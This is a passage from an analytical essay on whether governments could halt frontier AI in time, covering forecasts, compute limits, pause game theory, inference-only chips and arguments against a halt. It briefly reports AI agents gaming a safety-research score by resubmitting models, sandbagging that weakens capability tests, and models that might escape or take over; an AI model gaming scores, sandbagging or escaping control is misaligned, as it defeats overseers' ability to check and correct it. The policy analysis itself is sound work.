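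The 40 months also include a veto and a change of state. California's SB 53 took effect only 15 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, long enough for nearly four doublings at the faster rate and about two at the slower one. But California acted that quickly by passing a much weaker law. A binding limit would probably face more opposition, and an international one would also need other governments to agree.

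### What the forecasts imply

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has long forecast when the "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

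METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to shorten their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI.

There are good reasons to doubt such an early date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, says it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data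 on its own research work. The length of task that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This evidence is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but it covers only a few months and doesn't include Anthropic.

Others who follow the field closely are nearly as worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

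Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave later dates. In late July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker milestone combines several tests of language, mathematics and game playing, and the stronger one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. These forecasts came before METR's report on Anthropic.

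The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

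If a convincing warning arrived in December 2026, a government that took 15 months to bring a law into force would have it in place in March 2028, and one that took 40 months would have it in place in April 2030.

| Forecast | Expected date | If the law takes 15 months | If the law takes 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | Too late | Too late |
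| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's April median | Mid-2028 | In time, by a few months | Too late |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | August 2028 | In time, by about five months | Too late |
| General AI system, Metaculus | October 2032 | In time | In time |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050, if before 2100 | In time | In time |

The claim that governments would respond too late is strong if the danger arrives before March 2028. If it arrives between then and April 2030, whether they respond in time depends on how fast legislators work. After that, ordinary lawmaking could respond in time, provided the warning comes now.

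None of these milestones is itself a catastrophe. MIRI thinks superintelligence could follow within months or a few years after AI automates AI research, which would add some time to the early rows. But a model good enough at hacking or designing weapons could do enormous damage before reaching any of these milestones.

The time between the warning and the danger matters more than the date AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2050 but the first persuasive evidence of danger appears in 2049, governments will have no more time to act than in the shortest forecast. A government that treated the events of 2026 as sufficient warning could already be several months into its response. Even someone whose median forecast is 2050 might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% and want the government to prepare for it.

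### Why MIRI would not wait

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous ability, so governments should not put off a pause until the danger is clearer. They would set conservative limits well in advance instead of trying to stop just before a threshold.

The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic suggests that warnings may come late. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework. If she is right, people who study AI progress full time recognized an important threshold only after a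 company had passed it.

Nothing terrible happened when it did, though, and a threshold people notice late can still be useful if crossing it is survivable. The uncertainty also affects MIRI's own proposal, because Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore a cautious guess. Whether to accept it depends on how the harm from stopping too early compares with the harm from stopping too late. If stopping too late means extinction, a very cautious guess is reasonable.

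They also argue that a pause becomes harder once a dangerous model exists, because governments then have to control its use as well as training. Monitoring use is more intrusive than monitoring large training runs, which need thousands of specialized chips. An AI that could do AI research would be especially troublesome, because it might find more efficient training methods that weakened limits on hardware. While governments waited for a warning, more chips would spread around the world, and some governments might build secret data centres.

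Rodriguez makes a similar point about safety checkpoints, which require a company to stop if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability and the company can't show that the model is under control. By then the model already exists, so hackers could steal it or it might try to escape.

This is a good argument for acting before training finishes, but not necessarily for halting all frontier training today. A regulator could require tests at intervals during a training run and stop the run if the model's abilities rose too quickly. This would depend on the tests working, and sandbagging would be a serious problem. A fixed compute limit avoids that weakness because inspectors can count operations without testing the model.

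### Emergency powers

Governments can sometimes act without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it turned both models off for everyone that day.

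The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls. The order is also the clearest evidence that governments are not always too slow, because the administration needed no new statute and the models went offline within hours.

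The order is a weaker precedent for stopping a dangerous project. It restricted who could use the models but didn't forbid Anthropic from training better ones. Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, so the complete shutdown was partly a side effect. The order also applied to only one American company, which obeyed. The government reversed it after 18 days, which shows how easily an emergency measure can end, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem.

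Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A legislature could write such a power in advance and extend it to training, much as Newsom has proposed for California. Most of the slow work would then be done before a warning arrived. If testers needed two weeks to confirm a danger, the developer took 15 more days to report it and officials decided within a few days, the government could stop a project in about five weeks. That would be fast enough for any of the dates in the table except the very start of 2027.

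An emergency power is the best answer to the timing objection for supporters of disclosure, because officials need evidence to use one. But relying on it would make a missed warning more dangerous, since officials who had planned to act at the last moment would have no earlier limit to fall back on. They would also have to issue an order before the model spread. The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because both ran on systems that Anthropic could switch off. It could not have done the same to a stolen copy running in another country.

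## How long a halt would hold

Supporters of a halt reject disclosure rules because such rules don't stop the danger. By that standard, a halt would have to hold until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which MIRI thinks could take decades. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A halt that worked well at first could still fail in that time, because a secret project would probably need less computing power every year.

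### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A compute limit works only while a dangerous model takes more computing power than the limit allows. Algorithmic progress gradually undermines the limit, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. Nobody can measure the rate precisely, but under a starting assumption that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, over five years. A developer that kept to MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP could then train a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the halt, which is more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model.

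The number of chips inspectors have to look for shrinks at the same rate. Today a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month. Five years later, a developer could match the result in a month with about 410 chips. Over a year, it would need only 33, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers.

Governments could lower the compute limit every year so that it keeps capping capability at the same level. But after five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which four H100s could reach in a month, so inspectors would have to track very small groups of chips.

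Training efficiency may also improve faster than threefold a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it measured the improvement of models, not training efficiency. If efficiency gains sped up just as much, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall threefold twice a year, or ninefold in total. It would fall fourfold at the low end of METR's range and 27-fold at the high end.

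| Yearly cut in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP can do after five years, in today's terms | H100s needed to match a 10^26 run in a month, after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3,100 |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | About 410 |
| Ninefold | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP | About 2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,800, so how long a halt would hold is very uncertain. The ninefold row is probably too pessimistic for a halt. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI, and Anthropic can run large experiments that a halt would forbid.

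Algorithms are only part of the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, also lists distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many sites, and inference scaling, in which a developer gets better answers from a model by using more computing power each time the model runs. A cap on training compute doesn't limit inference scaling.

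### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training, because a fixed compute limit becomes less effective if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If restrictions halved the pace of progress, the 10^24 limit would take ten years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in five. If they cut the pace by 90%, it would take fifty years. There is no good evidence on how much the restrictions would slow progress.

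A halt could slow AI research considerably, because companies would lose the computing power for big experiments and researchers could no longer publish their best tricks for others to build on. But researchers would keep what they already know, and a small team can test some ideas on a few chips. AI models that stayed in use could also help with the research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might enforce such a ban. They could check that declared chips only run existing models, review training data, and use automated classifiers to look for signs of forbidden research in everything that users and models write. None of these checks works on chips the inspectors don't know about. A model can do research on relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

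Researchers in an undiscovered data centre could find more efficient methods, which would let the next secret project use fewer chips and so be harder to find. That project could then improve the methods further.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, is more hopeful about controlling newly made chips. It accepts that diverting enough chips gets easier as the number needed falls, but finds no particular cluster size at which control breaks down. This finding helps much less with chips already sold, which *The Closing Window* considers considerably harder to track than new ones.

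### Gan's model of a pause

A government that discovers a secret project still needs enough time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how much time two rival countries would have during a pause, and whether they would still want to keep the pause going.

In this scenario, one country leads another by six months. Both pause when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers, but they continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch the paused leader, even though it started only six months behind.

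In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A follower whose own research is faster catches up sooner.

The full version assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so their research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The leader is as far ahead as before but has less time to react.

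Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He gives each country the following payoffs, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not its rival pauses, as in the earlier lower-risk example of two developers. Each then gets a payoff of 1.0, though both could have had 2.5 by pausing together.

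Monitoring can deter cheating because a country that discovers it in time can restart its own programme. The cheater's payoff then falls from 3.2 to 1.0. If a country expects its rival to catch it in time with probability p, its average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. The payoff from keeping to the halt is 2.5, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

The chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where w is the response window in months and m is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's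 catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring that meets the 32% threshold lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

The parties can make a pause hold longer by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and verifying that they do. In Gan's example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and keeps cooperation possible through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The game stops applying at that point because a party that started cheating then could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

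| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower relies on diffusion for 41% of its initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
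| Follower has as much compute as the leader and gets no diffusion | Never possible |

These dates aren't forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks too, the original date could fall to month 12.4.

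Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a strategic victory, which probably makes the agreement look more fragile than it is. In his simulation, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats. Overtaking would therefore be a victory only if the follower's temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a war.

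ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, close to Gan's figure, and estimates that the gap would be only 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American companies so closely. This suggests that Chinese companies do better on their own than Gan's follower, whose own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The figures aren't directly comparable, but if China relies less on diffusion than Gan assumes, an agreement would run into trouble sooner.

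The result also depends on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%, and cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. In a milder scenario with a 28% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth so little that the countries would pay for adequate monitoring for only a few days.

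Deterrence at these levels would not be very reassuring to someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of cheaters in time, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, at more than three times the cost they would accept.

MIRI wants enforcement as well as monitoring, and the enforcement could help a lot. Suppose other countries could credibly punish a cheater without losing anything themselves, so that getting caught left the cheater with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0. A 22% chance of getting caught would then be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement in Gan's example would last almost to month 31.

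### The hardwired pause

The response window in Gan's model shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power that they could use for training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to prevent this, as Nautilus reported. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make inference-only chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

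Running a model only requires a chip to calculate an output from an input. Training one also requires working out how to adjust the model's numbers, and an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for this. Manufacturers could also build the chips to run only models that had passed a safety check. As these chips became available, governments would retire the old ones. People could keep using AI, but companies would have fewer and fewer chips they could use to restart the race.

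Three of the co-authors write in an opinion piece for Mint that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other has paused too.

The strictest kind of inference-only chip already exists. The startup Taalas sells a card with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into the silicon, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas claims that the card produces words about 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published an independent test. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny compared with frontier models, so this doesn't show that the method would work for something like GPT-6 Astra. Companies also have little reason to buy such chips while better models keep coming out, but a pause would remove that problem.

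The plan's main strength is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it relies on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Shipping one lithography machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so delivering one in secret would be hard. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

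China is trying to build its own complete supply chain. William Fithian, one of the co-authors, says in *Nautilus* that it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. A lot could change in ten years, and *The Closing Window* raises the speculative possibility of a new manufacturing method that wouldn't need enormous factories.

The existing chips are a more immediate problem. Fithian says most of them should be easy to find because companies record such expensive purchases and claim them on their taxes. That seems right for ordinary businesses, but smuggled chips won't appear on tax returns, and a government that wanted to hide a project could hide its records too. Fithian also acknowledges that tools for checking how chips are being used are still in development. The authors themselves warn that the pause might not last without a complete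 enough count of existing chips.

They argue that cheating would have to be on a huge scale to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. These are good reasons to think a secret project couldn't overtake today's best models soon, but weaker reasons to expect the pause to last ten years. If the compute needed to match Astra falls threefold each year, a project could do it after a decade with two of the same chips running for four to six months.

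Astra already exists, so the bigger worry is a much stronger model. Suppose a dangerous one would take 100 times as much compute as Astra with today's methods, or about 10 million chips. After ten years, a secret project would need about 170 chips if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or nearly 10,000 if it improved twofold. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding 10,000 chips but could easily miss 170. The pause could therefore plausibly last a decade only if algorithmic progress slows a lot or a dangerous model would take far more than 100 times Astra's compute.

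Restricting research would help a halt last longer, but the proposal would also allow internationally supervised "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use chips capable of training AI for declared and transparent projects. If they published more efficient training methods, cheaters could use them too.

The hardwired pause still has a big advantage over the kind Gan analyses. If the supply of training-capable chips stops growing, only better algorithms would shorten response windows, and retiring the old chips could lengthen them. Anyone who wanted to cheat on a large scale would first have to hide old chips or make new ones.

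### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Three writers in Mint think the history of nuclear containment shows that an agreement is worth trying. Countries that expect to deal with each other for decades may keep to an agreement because they would lose more from its collapse than they could gain by cheating. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson. There were five recognized nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article argues that American promises to defend allies did far more than the treaty to limit the spread.

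The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record looks fairly good if the aim is to slow proliferation. Of the four newer nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Most countries that could have built a bomb didn't. American protection surely explains part of this, but the treaty also gave inspectors a right to look for secret programmes, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

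The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is much less encouraging for a halt on superintelligence. The world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but if MIRI is right, it wouldn't survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so a halt that failed as often as the treaty did would be a disaster. A halt would also require more of the leading countries. The treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a halt would require the United States and China to stop work they are already doing.

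Inspectors would also have a harder job than they do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since the treaty took effect in 1970, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI model might fall by a factor of hundreds in five years. But a secret chip factory would be harder to build today than many nuclear facilities, and a ten-year pause would not have to last as long as the treaty has.

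The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran may be a closer comparison. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond if it cheated. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea of breakout time to an AI pause. It argues that when only one company can make a key component, as with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, governments can lock down the whole supply chain at once by overseeing that company strictly or halting its production.

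Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the United States still withdrew in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it. Good verification couldn't stop a government from leaving openly. Under a hardwired pause, a government that left after the old chips were gone would at least have to make new ones before it could train a frontier model, and other countries could refuse to sell it the equipment to make them.

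## The case against a halt

Some people would reject a halt even if governments could make it last. One group thinks superintelligence is a long way off, so a ban would target something that doesn't exist. The other accepts that the danger is serious but thinks a halt would make things worse, or that safety research can keep up without one.

### Doubts that superintelligence is coming

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, points out that many of AI's most impressive systems, including those that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic therefore wouldn't stall AI in general. But he also thinks the pursuit of superintelligence has led those companies into reckless experiments, and he wants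 them to make useful products instead.

*Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, gives technical reasons for doubt. It says that by 2024 the industry seemed to recognize that training on more data with more computing power was bringing diminishing returns. Companies hoped to compensate by letting models use more computing power while answering, but according to Brookings, the resulting gains were smaller and came only in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a developer can check the answers.

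Later evidence has gone against the claim that progress was running out. AI agents' time horizons grew until METR ran short of tasks hard enough to measure them, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The claim about checkable answers has held up better, since models still did worse on tasks that depended on judgement in METR's November tests. That weakness could delay superintelligence for a long time, but it is less reassuring about nearer dangers such as hacking, because an agent can easily check whether it has broken in.

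Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has little reason to fear the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, since in their view nobody could break it. They would lose much more under MIRI's proposed halt. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both well over the proposed limit. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

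### What delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the danger seriously but thinks people underrate the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence, if it went well, to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

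In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true if x is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

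Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(b + r) / (b − a)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and b and a are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table assumes that research cuts the risk by 5% a year.

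| Risk if launched today | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 40% | About 4.5 years |
| 90% | About 20 years |

Even under Bostrom's model, therefore, someone who shared MIRI's estimate of the danger should wait about two decades before launching. But that launch would carry a 32% chance of killing everyone, which MIRI would never accept.

Bostrom favors developing AI quickly, then pausing for a few months or years once a system is ready to deploy. Safety researchers could then study that system, and he expects them to learn fastest at that stage. MIRI wants to stop development before such a system exists.

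Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would also hurt industry and financial markets, and that the United States would lose its technological lead. They would exempt safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars. This exemption could save some medical research, including the kind of protein research Newport mentions, but not the cures that Bostrom expects only from superintelligence. MIRI argues that nobody will get those cures unless someone first learns to control superintelligence.

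### Surveillance and concentrated power

MIRI's draft agreement would bar anyone from holding chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need official approval. Inspectors would interview AI researchers to check that they weren't doing forbidden work, though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

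Bostrom fears that such a control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism. A pause that exempted national security might be worse, because it would move AI into the military, where the public can see less of it. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear publications, and that narrow powers and multilateral control would limit abuse. They also argue that a race is more likely than a halt to end in dictatorship. This is a strong argument against racing but a weaker one against licensing or a slower pace, which would require less surveillance than a halt.

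MIRI also defends the research ban as a way to avoid wider surveillance. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a single 2017 paper made today's language models practical. That paper introduced the transformer, a design that Scher and colleagues say cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. A few more breakthroughs like it could let people train dangerous AI on home computers, which governments would have to monitor. Watching a few thousand specialists now would be less intrusive, but only if the ban prevented those breakthroughs.

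Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause would become permanent, because leaders could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability first. Governments are unlikely to solve all of these problems, which makes Bostrom's worry more plausible.

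### War, secret projects and a fast restart

Under MIRI's draft, countries would first enforce the halt with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The target might retaliate, and Bostrom points out that even a false accusation of cheating could start a conflict. The draft's main text doesn't directly address this objection. Barnett and Scher's low rating for war doesn't answer it either, because the rating assumes that countries already cooperate.

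A halt could also favour the people least likely to respect it. The Washington Free Beacon argues that AI hacking tools have already spread too far to contain. It cites Chinese hackers who attacked Taiwanese government websites with a tool built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools under those conditions. MIRI's halt would let countries keep the tools they have but stop them from training better ones, while a secret project might carry on. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between letting a covert project reach superintelligence and abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

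Progress could also be faster once a halt ended, because companies would have more chips and possibly better algorithms than when it began. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. His model can be used to estimate the effect of a pause at the start of this period, assuming that computing power and research speed grow as fast as in his model of two rival countries. If companies kept buying chips during the pause and then went back to full speed, the period would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and less than four months after a three-year pause.

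MIRI's main text doesn't address this objection directly either. Its research restrictions would at least slow algorithmic progress, and one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored project that could proceed cautiously. The hardwired pause would also reduce the problem.

### Slowing down while AI does the safety research

Some people who expect superintelligence soon would rather slow it than stop it. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

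Gan examines a much shorter delay. In his model, a company stops improving its AI and spends all its computing power on safety research. It then resumes development at the normal pace, using a smaller share of its growing supply of chips, and puts the rest into safety research. In one version this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. But both the 75% and the starting estimate of how productive safety research is come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as estimated, no plan could keep the monthly risk to roughly 1% without delaying AI by more than a year.

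Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI can do some of that research. The study covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix each one in a small model.

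Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents could read each other's results before trying again. They could not copy a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each fault, they also hid one test from the agents.

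Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The top method for each fault also improved the score on the hidden test. The methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%. However, the human figure is an average for six researchers, and Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't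 treat this as a direct comparison.

In the most relevant test for superintelligence, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models have nearly equal general ability. Sonnet was also optimizing for a score on Petri, an automated audit, and Anthropic has admitted that its own pre-release audits missed severe misalignment in models involved in its 2026 security incidents.

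Cheating was a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. They point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future agents might try harder.

The bigger difficulty is that parts of alignment research have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither humans nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

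Scher and colleagues at MIRI similarly object that the plan works only if the early AI systems doing the research are either already aligned or safe to use even if they aren't, and that it would be hard to be confident of either. They also complain that no company has published a detailed plan. The August study weakens their case a little by showing that AI can do useful safety work now, but that work covered only faults for which tests already existed.

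Automated safety research and a halt may be compatible. Training a model for 30 minutes on one chip uses around 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times less than the amount that would need approval under MIRI's draft. If the research restrictions exempted safety work, much of the automated research could continue during a halt.

### Weighing the two risks

The choice can be written as an inequality. A halt is better than no halt if

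risk removed > risk added + benefits lost

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about 155 million more deaths. That is roughly the expected number of deaths from a two-percentage-point chance that everyone dies, since each percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

The example compares a ten-year halt with no halt, assuming governments have already agreed to the halt. Without the halt, superintelligence would arrive in three years in one case and in 25 in the other, roughly matching the shortest forecasts and the expert panel's median. All the inputs are illustrative. They include the assumptions that safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year with or without a halt, and that a halt removes no risk if it collapses early.

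| | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if launched today | 40% | 40% |
| Risk on arrival without a halt | 34.3% | 11.1% |
| Share removed by ten more years of research | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the halt lasts ten years | 60% | 60% |
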